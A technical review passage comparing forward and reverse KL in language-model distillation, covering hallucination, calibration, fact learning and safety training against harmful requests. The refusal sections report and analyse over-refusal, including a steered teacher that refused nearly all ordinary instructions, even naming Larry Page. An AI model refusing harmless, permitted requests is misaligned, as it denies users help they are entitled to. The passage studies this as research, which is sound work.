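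Kalai and colleagues use δ to measure miscalibration and show why cross-entropy training makes it small. They multiply the model's probability for every reply in A by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s is q(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model that can make this adjustment has not finished training. Zucchet and Linderman's entropy equation comes from a similar rescaling argument. However, a small δ is only a weak form of calibration, because δ compares probabilities at a single threshold.

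### How many errors to expect

For facts without a pattern, a second theorem ties the error rate to the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Alan Turing used such one-time items to estimate how often the next item would be something new. If a fifth of the examples are of this kind, about a fifth of future questions will concern facts that the model has never seen. With N training examples, the theorem states that with probability at least 99%,

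error rate ≥ one-time share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, a one-time share of 20% and δ = 0, the bound for birthdays is 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above the one-time share, so the bound is close to the best possible for large N.

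The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated, that each fact has a single wording, and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. The training text may include some "I don't know" answers. Many real facts follow patterns, so a model can guess better than the theorem allows. But real training text also contains errors, which a model can learn.

A model can also make errors because it is too simple. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word using only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model gives the same predictions for both, and if the two are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

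The first bound holds for any model, whatever loss it was trained with, so a model trained with reverse KL can make fewer errors on unlearnable facts only if δ is larger. Reverse KL allows a larger δ. The same rescaling shows that, at the minimum of reverse KL, the average of log(q/p) over the model's outputs must be equal inside and outside A, but this does not require q(A) to equal p(A).

In the earlier example of ten questions that look alike, δ is 0 for the forward KL imitator and 0.65 for the reverse KL imitator. The second imitator makes far fewer errors because it says "I don't know" much more often than the demonstrator. It is badly calibrated by this definition, although most users would prefer it.

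### Confident sentences from a calibrated model

A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right once in 365 times. But when it writes a reply, it states one date as if it were an established fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

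The model's uncertainty appears in the probabilities of only a few tokens. Suppose a false sentence about a birthday has twelve tokens. Ten are predictable, with a probability of 0.99 each, while the month has a probability of 1/12 and the day 1/30. The average token probability is 0.83, which looks confident, but the probability of the whole sentence is about 0.25%. Once the model has written a date in early March, it can add with near certainty that the person is a Pisces. This second statement follows from the first, so its high probability is also well calibrated.

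Asking the question again can reveal the model's uncertainty, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't work if the software always picks the most likely token, because the model then repeats the same wrong date.

Later training can also reduce the calibration that pretraining produced. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They attribute many of the errors that remain after post-training to grading. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess is always at least as good as abstaining. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one and abstaining earns none, the model should answer only if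 it is more than 90% confident.

### When the reference text is unfaithful

Kalai and colleagues assumed that the training text was true. An older argument against forward KL concerns references that are unfaithful to their source, such as a summary that mentions a fact missing from the article. In 2020, Daniel Kang and Tatsunori Hashimoto pointed out that log loss forces a model to cover these references too. If the model gives one of them a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that reference alone adds 46 nats to the loss.

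They preferred total variation, which corresponds to how easily a judge could tell the model's text from the references. Suppose 5% of references are unfaithful, and a model reproduces the other 95% in the right proportions but never writes anything like the unfaithful ones. Its total variation distance from the references is 0.05, so even a perfect judge shown equal numbers of both would identify the source only 52.5% of the time. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives the unfaithful references zero probability.

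Total variation is hard to minimise directly, so Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation. The developer first trains the model normally, then starts leaving out a fixed fraction c of examples, those with the highest loss. If KL is the forward KL from the remaining examples to the model, then

total variation from all the references ≤ c + √(KL/2).

The first term covers the examples left out, and the second comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the rest. On a summarisation task, human raters judged the resulting summaries more factually accurate than those from the baselines and about as accurate as the human references.

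The method depends on false references being hard to predict. It keeps common misconceptions, which have a low loss, and may drop unusual but true facts, which can have a high loss. Total variation itself does not favour truth either, because a model that can copy the references perfectly still minimises it by copying them all, including the unfaithful ones. It also does not stop a model from guessing. In the example of ten questions that look alike, the best imitator under total variation says "I don't know" 5% of the time, the same as under forward KL.

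### Calibration in MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues compared the calibration of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA students trained with different losses. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They tested the students on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

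| | SST2, calibration error | SST2, accuracy | BoolQ, calibration error | BoolQ, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.025 | 93.0% | 0.356 | 74.5% |
| Forward KL on the dataset's replies | 0.191 | 84.7% | 0.682 | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's replies | 0.243 | 66.5% | 0.681 | 62.8% |
| MiniLLM (reverse KL) | 0.099 | 89.7% | 0.502 | 67.8% |

MiniLLM had the lowest calibration error of the students on both tests, and Gu and colleagues suspected that forward KL had caused the others to assign probability to the wrong outputs. But the table does not isolate the effect of the divergence, for the same reasons that the MiniLLM diversity results do not. MiniLLM was also more accurate than the other students, and a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident.

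The BoolQ calibration errors are too large to come from overconfidence alone. A model that is right 63.5% of the time and always completely certain would have a calibration error of 0.365, not 0.682. In some groups of answers, the student must therefore have been less confident than its accuracy justified, which is a different fault from stating falsehoods with confidence. It may have given some probability to words other than "yes" and "no", which would fit the idea that forward KL leaks probability.

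### Overconfidence after on-policy distillation

Researchers have begun to report overconfidence in models trained with reverse KL. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) studied self-distillation in which the model ends each answer by stating its confidence as a number. The teacher sees a correct solution, so it is nearly always sure of the answer, and the student learns to state the same confidence.

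Their argument has three parts. First, a student cannot know how likely the teacher is to succeed, because that depends on a solution the student cannot see. The student's prediction of this probability with the smallest squared error would be its own success rate. Second, seeing the solution lowers the entropy of the teacher's reasoning. Third, developers choose helpful solutions, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student, and its success rate is a biased estimate of the student's.

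Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use, in which a model must choose the right function and fill in its inputs. They used two self-distillation methods, SDFT, in which the teacher is given a worked answer from the dataset, and SDPO, in which it is given one of the model's own successful attempts. The table gives average stated confidence in per cent and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher it was than accuracy.

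| | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 (58.7) | 97.2 (48.1) | 93.5 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 (32.4) | 99.6 (32.0) | 97.3 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 (49.3) | 88.2 (43.0) | 94.9 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 (36.7) | 98.1 (30.5) | 98.5 (30.5) |

After self-distillation, confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. The models were already badly overconfident before training.

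There is better evidence that SDFT can make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9% after SDFT, because nearly every answer got a confidence close to 1. The same measure also fell for Olmo on chemistry, but it rose in the other two cases.

Their remedy, CaOPD, changes the confidence that the student learns to state. The model attempts each training question several times, usually eight, and the share of correct attempts becomes the target confidence. CaOPD replaces the stated confidence with this number in both the student's answer and the solution shown to the teacher, then trains with reverse KL as before. Compared with SDFT, this reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.486 to 0.266 on chemistry and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool use, with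 slightly higher accuracy on both. On chemistry, the model became underconfident, stating an average confidence of 38% but answering correctly half the time.

The remedy lowered overconfidence without changing the divergence, so reverse KL alone does not explain the problem. The experiments did not test forward KL, but they included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.304 on tool use after training with GRPO, almost the same as the 0.298 with SDPO. This much miscalibration therefore does not require a well-informed teacher or a KL loss.

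If the teacher states full confidence whatever solution it is given, the student can match that confidence exactly without seeing the solution. Both directions of KL then have the same best student, which also states full confidence. The directions would differ if the teacher's confidence depended on whether the student's answer matched the solution. Suppose the student is right on 90% of similar questions but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose also that the teacher states full confidence 97% of the time after a right answer and 3% of the time after a wrong one, and otherwise states no confidence. The best student under forward KL would state full confidence 88% of the time, and the best under reverse KL 94%. Reverse KL would itself add some overconfidence in this case, but much less than the gaps in the table.

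A teacher can pass on overconfidence even when it is given no extra information. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. On factual questions, it attributes many of these failures to overconfidence that the teacher acquired in reinforcement learning. On reasoning tasks, some students had the opposite problem. They reached a correct intermediate answer, started to recheck it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time.

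### Learning new facts

A model can avoid some false answers by learning the facts, and here the direction of KL has a large effect. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 400 questions about news from after its training cutoff. The teacher saw the correct answer and scored each token of it, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without having the answer in its prompt. The researchers then changed only the direction of KL:

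| | LiveNews, correct | Tool use, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Forward KL | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| Reverse KL | 11.0% | 55.7% |

The LiveNews test questions covered the same events as the training sentences but in different words, so a model could not pass by memorising those sentences. The difference was larger on news, which was mostly new to the model, than on tool use, where it already succeeded a third of the time.

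That pattern fits reverse KL's weak gradient on tokens the student rarely produces, such as a name it has never learned to give as an answer. The experiment did not measure these gradients. It used one model and one learning rate, which may have suited forward KL better, and the tool-use test has only 97 examples.

Forward KL was not enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues also used it with SDFT, in which the student writes the training text, and the same model answered only 10.3% of the news questions correctly. Other learning rates helped little. When the student begins its answer with a wrong name, the teacher scores the continuation of a wrong answer and may give little probability to the right name at any later position.

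In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from skills more cleanly. They invented 25 tables of random facts, each giving a digit for every pair of digits, and trained a student on 20 of them. One teacher had also learned the other five tables. Another had learned only the student's tables but could combine their facts in more complicated calculations. The student was trained to match each teacher using reverse KL on the student's own text.

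Across four models, students of the second teacher solved on average 79.1% of problems with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables. When Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL in two of the models, much more of the factual knowledge transferred, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

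This result conflicts with the SDFT result on news, where the student learned few facts from training with forward KL on its own text. The form of the answers may explain the difference. In the tables, each digit is a separate fact, so the teacher can correct it even if the student got the previous digit wrong. In a news answer, one wrong name can spoil everything after it.

Forward KL can also slow the learning of facts that the teacher is unsure of. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and ordinary next-token training in 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 students. In pretraining from scratch, a moderate amount of forward KL improved recall of facts, while reverse KL did worse than next-token training on facts of every difficulty. In mid-training, a later stage on selected text, neither direction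 beat next-token training on recall.

He and colleagues attribute the change to which facts the student has left to learn. They sorted facts by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts on which the teacher was most certain, and 5% of the fifth on which it was least certain. For the facts the student had not learned, the teacher spread its probability over many answers. When the distillation loss and the next-token loss were weighted equally, the push towards the right token was about half as strong as in next-token training, for both directions of KL. Their remedy uses reverse KL on tokens where the teacher is confident and next-token training on the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the average reasoning score by 71% over next-token training and lowered recall by one percentage point.

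### Correct answers and false ones

Recall tests count correct answers, so they cannot show how often a model says something false. Of two models that each answer 38% of questions correctly, one may invent answers to the rest while the other says "I don't know". Learning more facts can also make a model less truthful elsewhere. After the news training, Zhu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model fell from 58.6% to 36.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ordinary fine-tuning had almost the same effect. SDFT, which also uses forward KL, lowered the score only to 53.9% but taught the model few of the facts. The harm therefore seems to come more from training on unfamiliar answers than from the direction of KL.

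No study published by early December 2026 appears to count false answers and abstentions separately under several divergences while keeping the teacher, the text and the amount of training fixed. Among the nearest comparisons, *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) compares distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on hallucination tests, which changes the training target as well as the loss. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) uses GPT-5-Mini to grade the factuality of students trained with several distillation losses. A small GPT-2 student scored 21.0 out of 100 with the paper's own loss and 19.5 with a variant of reverse KL, but a single grade does not show whether an answer was invented or incomplete.

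For calibration, *MaD-RL* (2026) derives separate rewards from forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon for matching the same target distribution, as a clean comparison requires. A similar experiment on factual questions would need a teacher that sometimes says "I don't know" to test the prediction that reverse KL makes a student abstain more often on questions it cannot answer.

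## Refusal and over-refusal

Refusals vary far less than helpful answers, because "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request, while a useful answer depends on the question. A model can therefore put much of its probability on a few stock refusals, which researchers can easily count. The first few words of a reply also tend to determine whether it is a refusal, so a small change in the probabilities of a handful of tokens can turn a whole reply from help into refusal. If some divergences lead a model to cover all of a demonstrator's behaviour and others lead it to concentrate on part of it, refusal rates are a good place to look for the difference.

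A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful reply, so a low rate of harmful replies doesn't show that a model has learned to refuse well. A comparison of divergences must also count refusals of harmless requests.

### Two requests that look alike

In this invented example, an imitator cannot distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one, and the two are equally common in training. The demonstrator, which can distinguish them, complies with the harmless request 90% of the time and with the harmful one 0.1% of the time, and otherwise refuses.

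Under forward KL, the best imitator averages the demonstrator's two refusal rates, 10% and 99.9%, so it refuses each request 55% of the time. Under reverse KL, it uses geometric means, as it did with "I don't know" answers. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.001), or 0.030, for complying and √(0.1 × 0.999), or 0.316, for refusing. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a refusal rate of 91% for each request.

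With only two options, reverse KL sets the model's odds of refusing to the geometric mean of the demonstrator's odds. The demonstrator's odds are 1 to 9 for the harmless request and 999 to 1 for the harmful one, so the model's are about 10.5 to 1. Reverse KL favors whichever decision the demonstrator makes more firmly, which here is refusal.

If the demonstrator instead complies with the harmless request 99.9% of the time and with the harmful one 10% of the time, the reverse KL imitator complies with each 91% of the time. Neither direction of KL inherently causes over-refusal. The table gives the share of requests that the best imitator refuses under each divergence, including an equal mix (half forward KL plus half reverse KL).

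| Demonstrator complies with harmless, harmful | Harmless requests for each harmful one | Forward KL | Equal mix | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 0.1% | 1 | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| 99.9%, 10% | 1 | 45% | 24% | 9% |
| 90%, 0.1% | 9 | 19% | 20% | 22% |

In the last row, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, and the two directions give almost the same result. The mix of requests in the training data can therefore matter more than the choice of divergence.

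These rates assume that the software samples its replies. If it always picks the more likely option, both imitators in the first row refuse every request and both in the second row refuse none, so a test run this way would miss the difference between the two imitators in each row.

### Where a reply becomes a refusal

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens that determine whether a model refuses. They took 500 replies that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests and, at each token, compared the model's distribution with that of a copy instructed to refuse, using the average of forward and reverse KL. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words that open a helpful reply, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting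 marks.

The teacher also becomes less useful as the student's reply gets longer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with refusal instructions continue replies that an untrained student had begun. The teacher completed replies safely less often when the student had written more of them. Their method therefore starts with training replies of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can complete at least 75% of them safely.

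Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total KL, much of it from differences in style. Of these high-KL tokens, 71% were function words, task-specific words, or places where teacher and student preferred the same token with different confidence. That 71% contributed about half of the high-KL group's KL.

Leaving such tokens out of the loss raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's average rate of safe replies from 83.5% to 89.2%, with about 9 training tokens per reply instead of 654. Over-refusal changed little, from 6.8% to 7.4%. The omitted tokens were still relevant to safety, since training only at function words raised the rate of safe replies from 54% to 76%, with fewer than two tokens per reply.

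The important words also change as a refusal proceeds. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) pushed a model towards refusing and looked for the tokens that became more probable. At the first token, these were words that start a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Over the first seven tokens, they included words that explain it, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

### Four comparisons of divergences

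These three papers all tested more than one divergence, as did Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. In all four, the teacher is a version of the student with some extra help in refusing, and the student writes the training text. The comparisons otherwise differ a great deal:

| | Teacher's extra help | Training requests | Students in the comparison | Safest divergence | Compared over-refusal? |
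|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Instructions to refuse or to help, depending on the request | 40,000, harmful and harmless | Qwen3-0.6B | Forward KL | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues | The request in English, and instructions to reason in English | Safety questions in four languages | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B | Reverse KL | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions to refuse | Part of the same set as Fu and colleagues | Not named | Forward KL | No |
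| Li and colleagues | A change to its internal activations | 100, all harmful | Four models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Not compared | No |

Fu and colleagues trained each student with a single random seed. The other three comparisons don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so none of the four shows how much the results would vary by chance.

### OPSA

In Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, the teacher's instructions allow only a refusal when the request is harmful, and forbid refusals and safety disclaimers when it is harmless. The student receives only the request, so it has to infer which instructions the teacher was given, as in the example of two requests that look alike.

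The figures for harmful replies come from three sets of harmful requests, and those for over-refusal come from XSTest's requests that sound alarming but are harmless and from WildBenign, the harmless part of a larger safety test. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful replies | 83.20 | 1.08 | 2.83 | 4.42 |
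| StrongReject, harmful replies | 61.90 | 14.48 | 15.23 | 18.96 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful replies | 52.60 | 19.93 | 22.58 | 22.88 |
| Average harmful replies | 65.90 | 11.83 | 13.55 | 15.42 |
| XSTest, over-refusal | 3.20 | 9.87 | 7.60 | 5.20 |
| WildBenign, over-refusal | 0.20 | 10.63 | 9.37 | 7.62 |
| Average over-refusal | 1.70 | 10.25 | 8.49 | 6.41 |

The students rank in the same order on all five tests. The forward KL student gave the fewest harmful replies and refused the most harmless requests, and the student trained on the mix did the opposite. With the two averages weighted equally, the students' combined error rates are 11.0%, 11.0% and 10.9%. The choice of divergence changed how readily the students refused requests of either kind, but it made almost no difference to how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

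Fu and colleagues chose the mix for their main experiments because users notice false refusals most. That is reasonable, but a developer more concerned about harmful replies could use the same results to justify forward KL.

Some details of the test weaken the comparison. Fu and colleagues chose each student's best checkpoint by its combined score on the same five tests, which can inflate the results for all three students. The paper also describes decoding in two ways. The main text describes always picking the most likely token, while an appendix describes sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and averaging three runs. The gap between forward KL and the mix on XSTest is about 12 of its 250 harmless requests.

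### The multilingual comparison

Qin and colleagues wanted to carry a model's caution in English over to languages in which it refuses less reliably. Their training questions were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and they tested the students in ten languages. MultiJail has 315 harmful requests in each language, and their version of PKU-SafeRLHF has 500. The figures are the percentage of replies that failed, averaged over the languages:

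| Student and test | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 12.79 | 10.85 | 10.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.53 | 8.02 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.84 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL did best every time, with Jensen-Shannon in the middle. However, a reply counted as a failure if it was unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence). Qwen3-8B writes poor Swahili. After training with reverse KL, 61% of its Swahili replies on MultiJail were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. Those invalid replies account for 6.1 of the 10.04 points in the table, so the gap between the divergences could reflect how often each student wrote garbled Swahili.

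The Llama results are better evidence because they include a negligible number of invalid replies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the failures fell from 192 of 5,000 replies with forward KL to 89 with reverse KL.

Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that mode-seeking suits the transfer of safe behaviour. The geometric mean is a more specific explanation. Suppose a student cannot tell two harmful requests apart, and the teacher refuses one 99.9% of the time and the other 60%. The best student refuses each 80% of the time under forward KL and 97% under reverse KL, so reverse KL would look safer in a test of only harmful requests. The same tendency could make the student refuse harmless requests that it mistakes for harmful ones, but the comparison did not measure this.

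### EOPSA and SafeSteer

Liu and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and a loss that uses only the token the student sampled. To save memory, they computed the first three over only 512 tokens at each position. Forward KL gave the best averages for both safety and reasoning, so they adopted it for EOPSA. Their description of this test doesn't include over-refusal rates.

Li and colleagues chose reverse KL for SafeSteer because they expected it to lead the student to a single, explicit way of refusing. They made the teacher by adding a "refusal direction", a fixed pattern of internal activity, to the model's activations at every token. They found this direction by comparing the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. To protect the student's other abilities, they applied the loss to only 50 tokens associated with refusal.

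They also trained students with forward KL but compared them with the reverse KL students only on mathematics and programming. The averages of the two tests, in per cent, were:

| Student | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.03 | 58.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.76 | 49.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.92 | 41.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.49 | 43.59 |

Li and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking is better for learning explicit refusals. The scores show that reverse KL did less damage to other skills, but they don't measure refusals.

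The restriction to 50 tokens may explain the gap better than mode-seeking does. SafeSteer sums q log(q/p) over those tokens without rescaling their probabilities, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. Each term is smallest when q is p/e, or about 37% of p. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, its term is lowest when the student gives it 0.33. If the forward KL version sums p log(p/q) over the same tokens, its loss keeps falling until the student has moved all of its probability onto them, which would leave none for the other words and symbols needed in mathematics or code. Neither loss is a true KL divergence, so the usual descriptions of mode-covering and mode-seeking don't apply.

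SafeSteer tests whether a student inherits a teacher's over-refusal. On 805 ordinary instructions, the teachers refused between 96% and 100%, and one declined to say who Larry Page is. The students refused between 1.2% and 4.0%, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. The students were trained only on harmful requests, so the loss never covered the teachers' refusals of harmless ones. The instructions were also easier than those in XSTest, since most contained nothing alarming. Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended", which can also appear in a helpful answer.

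### Why the mix refused least

Fu and colleagues suggest that forward KL, by covering the teacher's behaviour, suppresses harmful replies more strongly, while reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, better preserves the student's helpful replies. This fits how the two rank when each is used alone, but it implies that a mix should fall between them. Instead, the mix gave the most harmful replies and the fewest false refusals.

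In the example of two requests that look alike, the best refusal rate for the mix must lie between the best rates for the two directions of KL. Each direction has a single best rate, and its loss rises steadily on either side. Below the lower of the two best rates, both losses fall as the imitator refuses more, so their average falls too and the best rate for the mix cannot be there. The same reasoning rules out rates above the higher one.

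The gradients are another possible explanation. Under reverse KL, the student is slow to learn a reply that it rarely gives, but quick to correct one that it gives far too often. A model that rarely refuses should therefore learn to refuse faster under forward KL, while reverse KL should do more to remove false refusals.

That also fits the order of the two pure forms in OPSA. It also suggests that the mix would combine their strengths and reduce both kinds of error, but the student trained on the mix gave more harmful replies than either of the students trained on a pure form.

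A real network might still behave this way, because a mixed loss can move its shared weights to values that neither pure loss would reach. All three selected checkpoints came from the first of three passes through the data, so the students may not have been close to their best fit. The result may also be due to chance in training. The order was the same on five tests, but those tests all measured the same three students, so they don't show that another random seed would give the same order.

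The gradient explanation may help explain why the papers disagree. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful replies to 66% of the harmful requests in Fu and colleagues' tests, so it had much to learn about refusing. Qin and colleagues' two students failed on only about 21% of MultiJail before training, so the weak reverse KL gradient would have hindered them less. This is consistent with forward KL being safer in the first case and reverse KL in the second. But the teachers, languages and token weights also differed, and neither paper varied only the student's starting point.

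### Larger influences on over-refusal

The teacher's instructions had a much larger effect on over-refusal than the divergence did. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on small datasets with teachers whose instructions varied in strength. The weakest instructions turned 11% of the untrained model's replies to harmful requests from unsafe to safe, and the strongest turned 78%. After training, an average of 73% of replies on HarmBench were harmful with the weakest instructions, and 5% with the strongest. Over-refusal on WildBenign went from 0.3% to 23.5%, although Fu and colleagues say that it did not rise correspondingly.

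The mixture of requests also affected over-refusal. These small datasets contained 96 harmful requests and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. With the strongest instructions, over-refusal on WildBenign had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across mixtures. The three divergences differed by only 3 points on the same test, but those students trained on the full set of 40,000 requests, where results may be steadier.

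Over-refusal also varies widely between methods that all use forward KL. Liu and colleagues compared several on the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Method | Training text | Safe replies | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| STAR-1 | Safe replies from a stronger model | 88.3% | 22.8% |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own safe replies, written in advance | 79.5% | 2.6% |
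| Self-distillation on every token | The student's current replies | 83.5% | 6.8% |
| EOPSA | The same, with fewer tokens and a limit on length | 91.2% | 6.2% |

STAR-1 and ThinkSafe both use ordinary fine-tuning, yet STAR-1's over-refusal rate was almost nine times ThinkSafe's. EOPSA was safer than STAR-1 and had about a quarter of its over-refusal rate, so these methods differ in more than how readily they make a model refuse.

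A small change in model size can reverse which method refuses more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues found that on Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA with the equal mix refused 6.4% of harmless requests and ThinkSafe refused 14.8%. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA refused 11.9% and ThinkSafe 4.6%. They compared divergences only on the smaller model.
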